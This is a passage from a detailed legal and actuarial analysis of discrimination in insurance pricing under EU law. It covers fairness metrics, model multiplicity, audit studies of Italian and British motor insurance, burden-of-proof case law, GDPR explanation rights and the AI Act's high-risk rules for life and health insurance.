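| Full information | A €500, B €400 | A €450, B €350 | €130 | €0 |
| Ignoring D | €480 | €370 | €66 | €40 |
| "Discrimination-free" | €450 | €400 | €30 | €50 |
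| Equal averages, using D | A €435, B €465 | A €385, B €415 | €0 | €65 |
| One price for all | €425 | €425 | €0 | €68 |

Equalising the groups' average prices reduces accuracy more than the "discrimination-free" price does. Using D to equalise them recovers a little accuracy but makes a member of group B pay €30 more than a neighbour from group A with the same car and record. If D is sex or ethnic origin, EU law would almost certainly treat this as direct discrimination. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection to methods that transform rating factors before the model uses them, because the transformation also depends on D.

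Boonen and his co-authors tested one such method, the orthogonal model, which replaces each rating factor with the part of it that gender does not predict. It brought the average premiums of men and women closest together, especially in the generalised linear model, but treated similar customers less consistently. The barycentre method has the same purpose but only partly closed the gap in their data.

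Demographic parity can also force insurers to give up factors that are harmless in themselves. In Lindholm, Richman and colleagues' *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), two companies use a factor that fully explains expected claims, so the protected characteristic adds no predictive information. The factor correlates with that characteristic only at the first company, so parity would stop that company from using it but not the second, although the risk is identical.

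For similar reasons, Baumann and Loi conclude that demographic parity is not an appropriate standard for premiums, as summarised in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) builds on their work and proposes that premiums should match average claims within each group. Actuaries may find this more natural, but it can conflict with the law. In the first postcode, group A costs €500 and group B €400, so the insurer could meet this standard only by charging group A more.

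An insurer that meets one of these standards can therefore still lose a discrimination case. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that once an insurer makes the mix of groups in its tariff classes sufficiently alike, any further step must move some premiums away from the individual risk. But two tariffs whose classes are equally alike can lose very different amounts of accuracy in achieving the same result for each group, so an insurer that says fairness would reduce accuracy too much has to calculate the loss for its own tariff.

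### When several models predict almost equally well

A factor or model fails the necessity test if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the insurer's aim. Someone has to think of that alternative for a conventional tariff, but an insurer using machine learning can produce hundreds by changing the settings or just the random numbers used to start training.

Models with almost the same accuracy can make different predictions for individuals and groups, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions, although gender influenced one and the other relied on factors such as income and tax history. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues develop ways to sample similarly accurate models and conclude that developers need to look for the fairer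 ones deliberately.

Most of this work addresses American law. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain that a company there can defend a disparity with a business need, but the claimant can still win by presenting an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity. To test this idea, they generated random variants of models, some of which reduced the disparity on new data, occasionally with no loss of performance. However, their models select or reject people, whereas an insurance tariff sets an amount.

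The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided a case about a choice between models. But EU law requires the insurer to show that its means are necessary, and *CHEZ* requires a strict reading of that test for ethnic origin. An insurer that has two almost equally accurate models and uses the one with the larger gap between groups would struggle to show that the extra gap is necessary. It should have to use the other model unless it has a separate reason not to, such as being able to explain the price.

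It is harder to decide what "almost equally accurate" means. Suppose every claim in the postcode example costs €8,000 and no customer makes more than one a year. The chance of a claim then ranges from about 4.4 percent to about 6.3 percent, depending on the customer. Measured against actual claims, the typical error is about €1,793.4 with the price that ignores D and €1,793.7 with the "discrimination-free" price. Switching between the two changes every customer's premium by €30 but changes the typical error by less than 0.02 percent, because nearly all of the error comes from the randomness of accidents.

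A claimant could misuse such a figure to argue that the insurer gives up almost nothing, and an insurer could misuse it to present any improvement in its score as essential. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) make a related criticism of standard fairness metrics: their abstract units obscure the real consequences, and they do not show actuaries which customer segments are affected. Comparing premiums and average claims in euros for each segment would be more useful.

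The insurer should be able to keep as much accuracy as its legitimate aim requires. If it relies on adverse selection as a justification, it has to show that customers in the second postcode would leave if their price rose from €370 to €400, and a better statistical score does not prove that.

An insurer could also set prices halfway between those that ignore D and the "discrimination-free" ones, at €465 and €385. The average gap would fall from €66 to €48, while the typical error compared with expected cost would rise only from €40 to about €43. Moving fully to the discrimination-free prices would reduce the gap by another €18 but raise the error to €50. Small moves away from the most accurate price usually add little error, so an insurer that refuses to make any has a weak case.

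Laufer and his co-authors show that someone who knows all the past data can almost always construct a model that looks both more accurate and less discriminatory than the one in use, for instance by memorising the outcomes. Such a model would be useless for new customers. They therefore argue that courts need a standard of reasonableness that covers whether a proposed model is likely to work in future. In insurance, the insurer's model and the proposed alternative could both be tested on claims from a later year, which neither side could have used to build its model.

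An insurer also cannot search forever for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) provides a rule for when to stop. As a developer keeps retraining a model, the method calculates a high-probability upper limit on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. The developer could show the result to a court as evidence of good faith.

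In Europe this would be useful but incomplete evidence. It would show that retraining the same kind of model was unlikely to help. It would not show that the insurer needed the postcode, that asking about mileage would be pointless, or that the insurer could not have halved the postcode's effect. Good faith also matters less in EU law, which tests objectively whether the means were necessary.

Selecting a model by its group gap carries a much lower risk of direct discrimination than adjusting prices by group, as in a tariff that adds €65 for one group and subtracts it for the other. The insurer uses D to compare models, but the chosen model still gives two customers with the same rating factors the same price.

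### Factors that predict without an explanation

A machine-learned model may use a factor because it predicted past claims, even though no one knows why it did. Some of these correlations are accidental. If an insurer tests 1,000 irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 will appear to predict claims. Those 50 will not predict next year's claims, so basing prices on them is not an appropriate means of matching premiums to risk. Testing on new data should expose most of them.

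Other correlations are stable but still hard to explain. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum suggests that a house number might predict car insurance claims because a very high number may indicate a block of flats in an area with more crime. He says the correlation may well exist, but customers see only the price difference, and sometimes even the insurer cannot explain it.

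The Dutch equality body accepted in the Dazure case that a correlation can be enough, so an insurer need not prove what causes its claims. But if a pricing factor disadvantages an ethnic group, not knowing the cause weakens the insurer's defence. Suppose a letter in the house number predicts claims because people in flats park on the street. An insurer that knows this can ask about parking instead, which measures the risk directly and may disadvantage the group less. Without knowing the cause, it can hardly show that no better alternative exists.

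Lindholm and his co-authors give two examples that help sort such factors. A customer's native language may predict claims almost entirely because it reveals ethnic origin. Diabetes is also more common in some ethnic groups, but it raises health costs directly. Checking whether a house number still predicts claims within each ethnic group would show whether it is more like language or diabetes, even if the exact cause remained unknown.

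If an unexplained factor does not disadvantage a protected group, equality law does not apply, however odd the factor seems. Van Bekkum doubts that banning individual factors would solve this problem, because an algorithm will find others.

Many people still object to such prices. *Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 999 people in the Netherlands, who rated insurance practices from 1 (completely disagree that it is fair) to 5 (completely agree). Only premiums based on the customer's driving behaviour, recorded by a tracker in the car, or on the car's maximum speed scored above the neutral 3. Respondents considered odd or even house numbers the least logical basis for a car insurance premium.

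The more logical respondents found a practice, the fairer they considered it. How logical a practice seemed accounted for 84 percent of the variation in perceived fairness, while how much customers seemed able to influence the premium accounted for 54 percent. However, respondents found it logical to use the price of the car but did not rate this above neutral for fairness. They may have judged the logic of a practice partly by whether they liked it, so the survey does not prove that a better explanation would change their minds.

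One question described a case much like the Dazure policy, in which a life insurer charged poorer people more. It explained that people with a migration background would therefore pay more on average. This pricing scored about 2.0 for fairness. Burglary insurance that cost more in neighbourhoods with many burglaries, and so cost poorer people more, scored about 1.8. The obvious link between burglaries and claims was evidently not enough to make the pricing seem fair when poorer people paid more.

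These answers come from an online panel that was not fully representative, and people who call a discount unfair may still accept it. The researchers do not argue that the law should ban whatever a majority dislikes. A court applying the necessity test would ask some of the same questions as the respondents, such as what a factor has to do with the risk, but it would not decide by majority opinion.

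Meeting most fairness metrics would not resolve their objections, because these metrics compare outcomes between groups. An insurer could charge every ethnic group the same average premium and still charge the resident of number 10A more than the neighbour at number 10.

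## Proving a disadvantage and testing the insurer's defence

A customer who suspects discrimination usually sees only their own price, while the insurer can compare the prices of all its customers. EU law partly makes up for this by dividing the burden of proof. Under Article 8 of Directive 2000/43 and Article 9 of Directive 2004/113, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination. The insurer must then prove that it did not discriminate. For age and disability in consumer insurance, who has to prove what depends on national law.

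### What the claimant has to show

In the earlier example of two postcodes, a model that ignores the protected characteristic charges group A €458 on average and group B €392. A claimant who can show this €66 gap has shown a disadvantage and does not have to explain its cause. If the insurer replies that group A has higher claims costs, it is offering a justification that it must prove. Insurers often hold the information needed to show a group disadvantage, as Beale notes of employers in a training paper on EU discrimination law.

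A gap between two groups' average prices can have an innocent explanation, such as one group including more young drivers. A careful claimant will therefore compare customers of the same age with similar cars and claims records where the data allow. The data must also be good enough. The case digest *Discrimination – Shifting Burden of Proof* describes *Enderby* (1993), in which a British speech therapist compared pay in her mostly female profession with that of pharmacists and clinical psychologists. The Court of Justice left it to the national court to assess her statistics, including whether they covered enough people and reflected more than chance.

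Direct use of a characteristic is easier to prove than a proxy effect. A tariff normally gives the same price for the same answers, so if a quote changes when the customer changes only the birthplace, birthplace affects the price. A single pair of quotes can show this if the tester repeats them to rule out a price update in between. This test cannot find a proxy effect through postcode or occupation, because it keeps both the same. To find one, the claimant needs data on groups of customers.

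### *Danfoss* and *Meister*: when nobody explains the price

*Danfoss* (1989) concerned a Danish company that paid everyone in a wage grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not tell how the company calculated their supplements. Their union showed that, among 157 workers, men earned 6.85 percent more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise she could show only the average difference, and her right to equal pay would have little effect.

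A customer faces a similar problem with a machine-learned price so, by analogy, a claimant who showed that one ethnic group paid more on average would not have to identify the responsible factor. An insurer that could not explain its own prices would then have to disprove discrimination without knowing what had caused the difference.

The analogy is imperfect, because workers in the same wage grade are more obviously comparable than customers with different risks. An insurer might also argue that its tariff is not totally opaque because it publishes the rating factors, though a list of 200 factors reveals little about their effects. The Court later refined the rule in *Cadman*. According to a summary in lexnet.dk's *Jurisprudence of the European Union*, the burden of proof does not shift for pay based on seniority unless the worker shows that discrimination is likely. Courts might similarly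 require no special defence of a familiar factor such as a driver's claims history until the claimant raises a real doubt, but they would be unlikely to treat a house number this way.

An insurer that cannot explain an individual price can still defend its results. It can show how much less accurate the model is without the disputed factor or, if it has data on its customers' ethnic origin, compare premiums with claims for each ethnic group.

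A German company rejected a Russian-born engineer who appeared to meet the requirements of its job advertisement, and refused to say whether it had hired someone else. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to this information under the equality directives, but that the refusal could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Brightmine's *EU law does not require employers to disclose details* explains that the national court must also consider whether the refusal undermines the aims of the directives.

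An insurer's silence is therefore not enough by itself, but it could be enough if the claimant also has suspicious quotes or evidence of higher prices in minority districts. An insurer that honestly says it does not know why the model produced a price gives a court less reason to suspect concealment than one that refuses to answer. But that answer does little to help the insurer at the next stage, where it has to prove that the price difference is necessary.

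### *Seymour-Smith*: why generalisations are not evidence

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two British women challenged a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met this condition. The Court doubted that the gap was large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it stayed fairly constant over a long period.

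The British government argued that the rule encouraged employers to hire. The Court replied that "mere generalisations" about a measure's ability to encourage recruitment did not show that the aim was unrelated to discrimination, or that the measure was suitable. The House of Lords still upheld the rule in 2000, partly because governments have broad discretion in social policy. Insurers have no comparable discretion when they set prices, so a court should require stronger evidence from them.

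"Machine learning predicts claims better than regression" and "low-risk customers leave if they pay too much" are both generalisations of this kind. To turn either claim into evidence, the insurer would need results from its own model and customers. A general report on the benefits of AI would not help. The insurer can provide these results even if it cannot explain every price.

### Italian car insurance: identical drivers, different birthplaces

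Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) used paired tests in Italy, where insurers had already faced lawsuits for charging foreigners more. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, they entered 2,160 driver profiles on a comparison website in July 2020 and collected 19,608 quotes from nine insurers. For each combination of age, city, car, mileage and claims history, they made 12 requests that differed only in sex and birthplace. They repeated the first request at the end of some sets to measure random price changes.

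*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study in January 2024 with 7,680 queries and a partly different set of drivers. The table shows the median price difference from an otherwise identical driver born in Milan, based on the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Birthplace | July 2020 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | €7 | €2 |
| Naples | €53 | €113 |
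| Romania | €39 | Not tested |
| Ghana | €84 | Not tested |
| Laos | €78 | Not tested |
| Morocco | Not tested | €252 |
| China | Not tested | €128 |

The median difference between repeated identical requests was zero in both years, so both studies show direct use of birthplace. Neither controlled for claims costs, but these would be relevant only to a justification. Because the driver profiles changed, the table does not prove that the surcharges grew. They clearly had not disappeared, however, despite the Italian supervisor's non-binding request in 2014 that insurers stop taking country of birth into account.

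Some of the surcharges are hard to explain with claims data. Fabris and his co-authors also collected 288 quotes on one insurer's own website. The median surcharge there was €213 both for drivers born in Ghana and for those born in Laos. Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, far too few to estimate their claims reliably. The identical medians suggest that the insurer put both countries in one group.

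An Italian insurer had previously told the national anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace as a proxy for the country where a driver had learned to drive. That cannot explain the surcharges on this website, because the researchers entered on its form a date of arrival in Italy that was two years before the driver got a licence.

Four of the nine insurers did not appear to use sex or birthplace directly. Fabris and colleagues concluded that using these characteristics was not a "fundamental business need". This resembles the argument in *CHEZ* that other electricity companies managed without high meters. The evidence is not conclusive, because the four insurers may have attracted different customers or used other factors that correlate with birthplace. But an insurer that calls birthplace indispensable would have to explain how its competitors price policies without it.

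The median difference between men's and women's quotes was zero in both studies, but in 2020 only 39 percent of the male-female pairs had quotes within €5 of each other, compared with 89 percent of repeated identical requests. The comparison website caused some of the largest differences. In the 5 percent of pairs where the woman's cheapest quote was furthest above the man's, the insurer that had offered the man's cheapest quote was usually missing from the woman's results.

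On an insurer's own website, where that cannot happen, about 20 percent of the pairs still differed by more than €5, compared with 4 percent of repeated requests. Most of these differences were small, but the unisex rule applies to differences of any size. If the insurer had no other explanation, this would be good evidence that it had unlawfully used sex directly in setting prices.

### The dispute over a British "ethnicity penalty"

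Research in Britain has mostly compared areas. *Discriminatory pricing* (2022), an exploratory study by the consumer charity Citizens Advice, used data from more than 18,000 people who had asked the charity for help with debt. People of colour reported spending £250 a year more on car insurance than white people, and the pattern remained after the study controlled for gender, age and income. In a 2024 update with 20,495 people, the gap was £307.

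The charity also obtained 649 quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. It kept most details the same, including the car, job and absence of claims, and found an "ethnicity penalty" of £280. Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance ethnicity penalty* reports that the average quote in one low-crime area with mostly minority residents was more than double that in a largely white area with much more crime.

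Citizens Advice acknowledged that everyone in an affected postcode pays the higher price. It still saw a penalty on people of colour because 26 percent of them lived in such areas, compared with 2 percent of white people. Its study shows a correlation between premiums and an area's ethnic composition. A proxy effect could explain this, but so could higher claims costs, which the charity could not control for. The study's eight postcodes are also too few to represent the country.

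The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, had much better data. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with more than half the market. They did not know customers' ethnicity, so they used census figures for areas of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They compared premiums after accounting for each insurer's own estimate of claims costs, the customer's age, the type of policy, whether the area was urban and several other factors.

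Most of the gap disappeared. In Luton, where 43 percent of residents were from ethnic minorities and the average premium was £627, a difference of almost £300 shrank to £28. The unexplained difference was £24 on a premium of £767 in West London, and £4 on £356 in Ipswich. The researchers suggest that operating costs, extra charges for uncertain risks or missing risk factors could explain the rest.

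This is strong evidence that insurers do not add a large margin in minority areas on top of their expected costs, but much weaker evidence that the expected costs themselves are free of proxy effects. In the earlier postcode example, the insurer charges exactly what its model predicts, €480 and €370. A study that controlled for those predictions would find no unexplained difference, even though €36 of the €66 gap between the groups comes from the model's use of postcode as a proxy.

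Actual claims would provide a better test. Barakov and colleagues found that these also generally rose with the minority share of an area, which supports the insurers. However, they could not repeat the main analysis with actual claims because 53 percent of the values were missing or zero. Actuaries have models for zeros, which are normal in insurance because most drivers make no claim in a given year, but nobody could tell which of these zeros meant "no claim" and which meant "not reported". An insurer defending its own tariff should be able to tell them apart.

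An insurer that only averaged its claims data by area would not detect a proxy effect, even if the data were complete. It would also have to compare claims within each ethnic group.

Croucher (2025), in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*, reported the FCA as saying that higher claims costs were the reason for higher premiums in most cases. The research note is more cautious, describing its analysis as "descriptive and not causal". It also controls for which firm sold each policy. That is a sensible way to test whether customers of the same firm pay different prices, but it removes any gap that arises because people in minority areas more often buy from expensive insurers.

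Given the FCA study, the £250 and £307 figures are poor estimates of what ethnicity adds to a premium. But a gap in premiums is still a disadvantage in law even if claims costs can explain it, and that explanation is part of the insurer's defence. Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get different outcomes. The major motor insurers told the FCA that they do not collect data on ethnicity, so they would have to rely on area figures or estimates to compare outcomes between ethnic groups.

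### Dutch house numbers

The Consumentenbond found in 2015 and again in 2022 that Dutch car insurance prices could differ between neighbours. These comparisons show that insurers used the house number or something tied to the exact address, but not that they directly used a protected characteristic. They also do not show that prices correlated with one, because the organisation did not check whether people who paid more differed in ethnic origin from those who paid less. Nor did it control for claims costs.

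A claimant would have to prove that link, for example by showing that people of one ethnic origin live at addresses with a letter more often than others do. Van Bekkum notes that the television programme *Radar* reached similar conclusions in 2021, so the Consumentenbond's finding was not just a product of its method. Little has changed since then, and Radboud University quotes van Bekkum as saying that the Dutch government leaves non-life insurers free to do as they please, although parliament has considered protecting characteristics such as income.

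### The right to an explanation of an automated price

Customers may be able to get more information under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

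In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a data company that sells risk scores to insurers. If so, an insurer could not avoid the rules on automated decisions by buying the score from someone else.

It is less clear whether a price affects a customer significantly enough. A refusal to insure someone probably does, and a very high price for compulsory motor cover may too, but a difference of €30 between neighbours may not. The main case on explanations arose from a mobile phone contract costing only €10 a month, but the dispute before the Court was about what the company had to explain, so the Court did not settle how serious the effect must be.

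In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. This matters for insurers that explain a complex model with a simpler one, because a simpler model that gives a different price does not explain the real decision.

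The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let the customer see which personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decision. It suggested that describing how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

An insurer can do this even if nobody understands its model. In the postcode example, it can run the model again with the second postcode and tell a customer who pays €480 that the price there would be €370. But changing one factor can give a misleading answer. If the model can infer the same information from the house number and the type of home, changing the postcode alone might barely affect the price.

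Such an explanation helps a claimant identify a suspicious factor but does not prove a group disadvantage. The claimant still has to find out who lives in each postcode and what other people pay. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value of each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding 12 months. Information like this would be more useful in a discrimination case, but it may include trade secrets or other people's data.

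Under the Court's ruling, an insurer that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also found that Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR by generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

These rights partly fill the gap left by *Meister*, where a rejected job applicant had no right to the employer's information under the equality directives. A customer who receives an automated decision covered by Article 22 has a right to an explanation, and an insurer that refuses to give one breaches the GDPR. A court hearing a discrimination claim could also take the refusal into account.

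### What the new directives on equality bodies add

Few customers will go through all this to recover €30 a year. An equality body can compare many customers and spread the cost of expert help, but it needs access to the insurer's data. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) warns that opaque systems make discrimination hard to identify and challenge. The report deals mainly with public authorities, and equality bodies often struggle even to learn which systems these authorities use.

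Two directives adopted in 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies. Directive 2024/1499 is the relevant one for consumer insurance, because it covers ethnic origin in general and sex in goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 covers equal treatment of men and women at work. Both require member states to give equality bodies sufficient resources and protect their independence.

An equality body that suspects discrimination must be able to open an inquiry, even if nobody has complained. National law must provide effective access to the information and documents needed to establish whether discrimination occurred, though a state may give these investigative powers to another competent body. In an insurance case, the documents could include the tariff, claims data, results of earlier tests and any documentation that the AI Act requires.

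The directives also require states to let equality bodies submit observations in court and act in at least one further way: suing on behalf of victims, supporting victims in their own cases, or suing in the public interest. States need not allow public-interest suits, although these would suit pricing cases best because an equality body could challenge a tariff without first finding a customer willing to sue.

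The new standards do not extend discrimination law to new areas. A body investigating age or disability discrimination in privately bought insurance still depends on national law for its powers.

Member states had until 19 June 2026 to implement both directives. Some reforms were still in progress shortly before then, including in Germany, where the first reading of the equal treatment bill was scheduled for eight days before the deadline. Where a state has not yet passed the necessary law, an equality body cannot use the directives themselves to force a private insurer to hand over its tariff.

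## What AI and insurance supervision rules add

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require some insurers to test their pricing models and keep the results, and insurance supervisors expect the same of the others. These records will help equality bodies investigate tariffs. Both sets of rules govern how an insurer builds, checks and documents a pricing model, but complying with them is not a defence to a discrimination claim. A neutral factor that puts people of one ethnic origin at a disadvantage still needs an objective justification.

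### Which pricing models count as high-risk

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists by use in Annex III. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out the four uses listed under essential services: deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, sorting emergency calls, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include motor or home insurance.

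The Act treats life and health insurance pricing as high-risk because, according to its preamble, such pricing can affect people's livelihoods and exclude them from cover. That is a good reason to include life insurance but a weak one for leaving out motor liability cover, which drivers must buy and which the Italian tests found insurers openly pricing by birthplace. A motor insurer can use the same gradient boosting software as a life insurer without any of the high-risk duties.

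A life insurer's model is high-risk only if it is an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its capacity to infer from input how to produce an output. Gradient boosting almost certainly qualifies, but conventional regression may not. EIOPA cites Commission guidelines that exclude systems that improve or approximate established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This exclusion does not clearly cover a whole tariff built with a generalised linear model.

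The European actuaries' association has asked the Commission to confirm that transparent methods such as generalised linear models and mortality tables are not AI systems. It also wants classification to depend on how autonomously a system works, and an actuary's sign-off to count as human oversight. Hadjistyllis (2026) summarises the association's consultation response in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*.

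These requests are reasonable for limiting paperwork, but they would exempt some models that can discriminate. In the earlier motor example, an ordinary regression that left out sex gave an engine factor of 1.40 instead of 1.25, because more men drive powerful cars. An actuary could have approved that tariff in good faith. Xenidis's report for the Council of Europe covers simple rule-based systems as well as AI because both can discriminate.

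The association also wants the Commission to look at the risk a model assesses rather than whether the law classes the product as life, health or non-life insurance. This could matter for a motor policy that also pays a fixed sum if the driver is injured. The injury cover resembles health insurance, but the customer buys it as part of a non-life product.

The consultation concerned the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Lehtmets (2026), in *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*, reports that the draft deals with products including long-term care, personal pensions, credit life, motor and home insurance. The guidelines will not bind courts, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026), expects authorities enforcing the AI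 Act to use them as a benchmark. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. National supervisors are also drawing attention to the draft, including Latvijas Banka in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

Life insurers will find it hard to avoid the high-risk category in other ways. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare a human decision, but the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Predicting a customer's risk of death from personal data is very likely profiling. Combining pricing with fraud detection does not help either. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that the exclusion for fraud detection in credit scoring has no equivalent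 in life and health insurance.

### What a life insurer will have to do

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing model and uses it under its own name is both. If an insurer buys a finished model, the vendor is normally the provider.

Article 10 requires the provider to train and test the model on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

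If the Dazure policy had used a machine-learned model under these rules, the provider would have had to examine whether postcodes disadvantaged people of non-Western origin. The reference to fundamental rights probably extends the check to age and disability, even though national law decides whether an insurer may use these traits. However, Article 10 does not define bias or set a maximum level. A provider could find a difference in premiums, reduce it slightly and argue that this was an appropriate measure.

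Under Article 11, the provider must also draw up technical documentation before it puts the system into service. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- what the system is meant to optimise, and how relevant its different parameters are
- any trade-offs the provider made between technical solutions
- the tests it ran, including those for potentially discriminatory effects
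- how accurate the system is for particular groups of people

Article 27 separately requires anyone who uses a high-risk system to set insurance prices to first assess its impact on fundamental rights, as Smuha notes in a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The insurer must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer and how people will oversee it. It must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how customers can complain, and notify the authority of the results.

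This assessment comes closer to the justification test than Article 10 does, because it concerns harm to people and not only data quality. But the insurer doesn't have to show that the harm is proportionate to its business interest, or that it considered doing without the factor.

### Dates and changes under the Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applied to insurers in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

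| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force, with a new rule on using sensitive data to detect bias |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including life and health insurance pricing |

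Older models can stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. A life insurer that puts a model into service in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting these duties unless it significantly changes the model's design. Insurers regularly refit their models with new claims data, which might not count as a significant change, but adding house numbers as a new factor more likely would. Equality law has no such transition period, so a customer can challenge the price from the first day.

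The Omnibus also reduced some of the paperwork. Insurers can reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment they carry out under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire to help them. Small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies may submit simpler technical documentation.

The amended Article 77 gives equality bodies a clearer way to obtain that documentation. They can request any document that exists under the Act and that they need for their work. They must ask the market surveillance authority, which for insurers is normally the national financial supervisor, and that authority must obtain the document from the insurer if necessary. Equality bodies keep any power they have under national law to ask the insurer directly. Article 77 is of little help with a motor tariff, because the Act does not require the insurer to create such documents.

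### Testing for ethnic bias without data on ethnic origin

An insurer needs to know its customers' ethnic origin to test its prices for ethnic bias, but Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The list of special categories of data, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A motor insurer can therefore check its tariff for a gap between men and women under the ordinary GDPR rules, but not for a gap between ethnic groups.

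Customers can give explicit consent, but it must be freely given, and they may doubt that they are free to refuse when an insurer asks about their ethnic origin during an application. Many may still refuse, and if people who have had bad experiences with insurers do so more often, the answers will be misleading.

Van Bekkum devotes a chapter of his dissertation to the exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act and identifies several limits on it. The exception covered only high-risk systems, so a motor insurer could not have used it. It applied only to providers, which excluded an insurer that bought its model. The processing had to be strictly necessary, and the rest of the GDPR still applied.

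The Digital Omnibus deleted this exception six days before it was due to apply and replaced it with Article 4a, which removes the first two limits. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now process special categories of data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. The legislature reasoned that protecting people from such bias is a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for exceptions.

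The insurer must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the insurer documents it.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The insurer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
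6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions address the danger that a file on customers' ethnic origin could leak, or that the insurer could later use it for marketing or pricing. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported keeping the limits tight, with a clearly defined scope, strong safeguards and a test of strict necessity.

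How much data is strictly necessary depends on what the insurer wants to find out. In the earlier postcode example, a model that ignores ethnic origin charges group A €66 more on average than group B. A random sample of 150 customers from each group would normally be enough to estimate this gap to within about €10. An insurer that only wants to know whether a disadvantage exists would therefore struggle to justify asking every customer about their ethnic origin.

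Justifying the gap takes far more data, because most customers make no claim in a given year. In the first postcode, group A costs €100 more than group B. If every claim costs €8,000, the insurer would need a year's claims from more than 10,000 customers of each group in that postcode to measure the difference to within €50, and few insurers have that many. They could use several years of claims or combine similar postcodes, but the fourth condition appears to stop them from pooling data with competitors. Where national law allows it, a statistics office that already holds data on origin could make the comparison and return only group totals.

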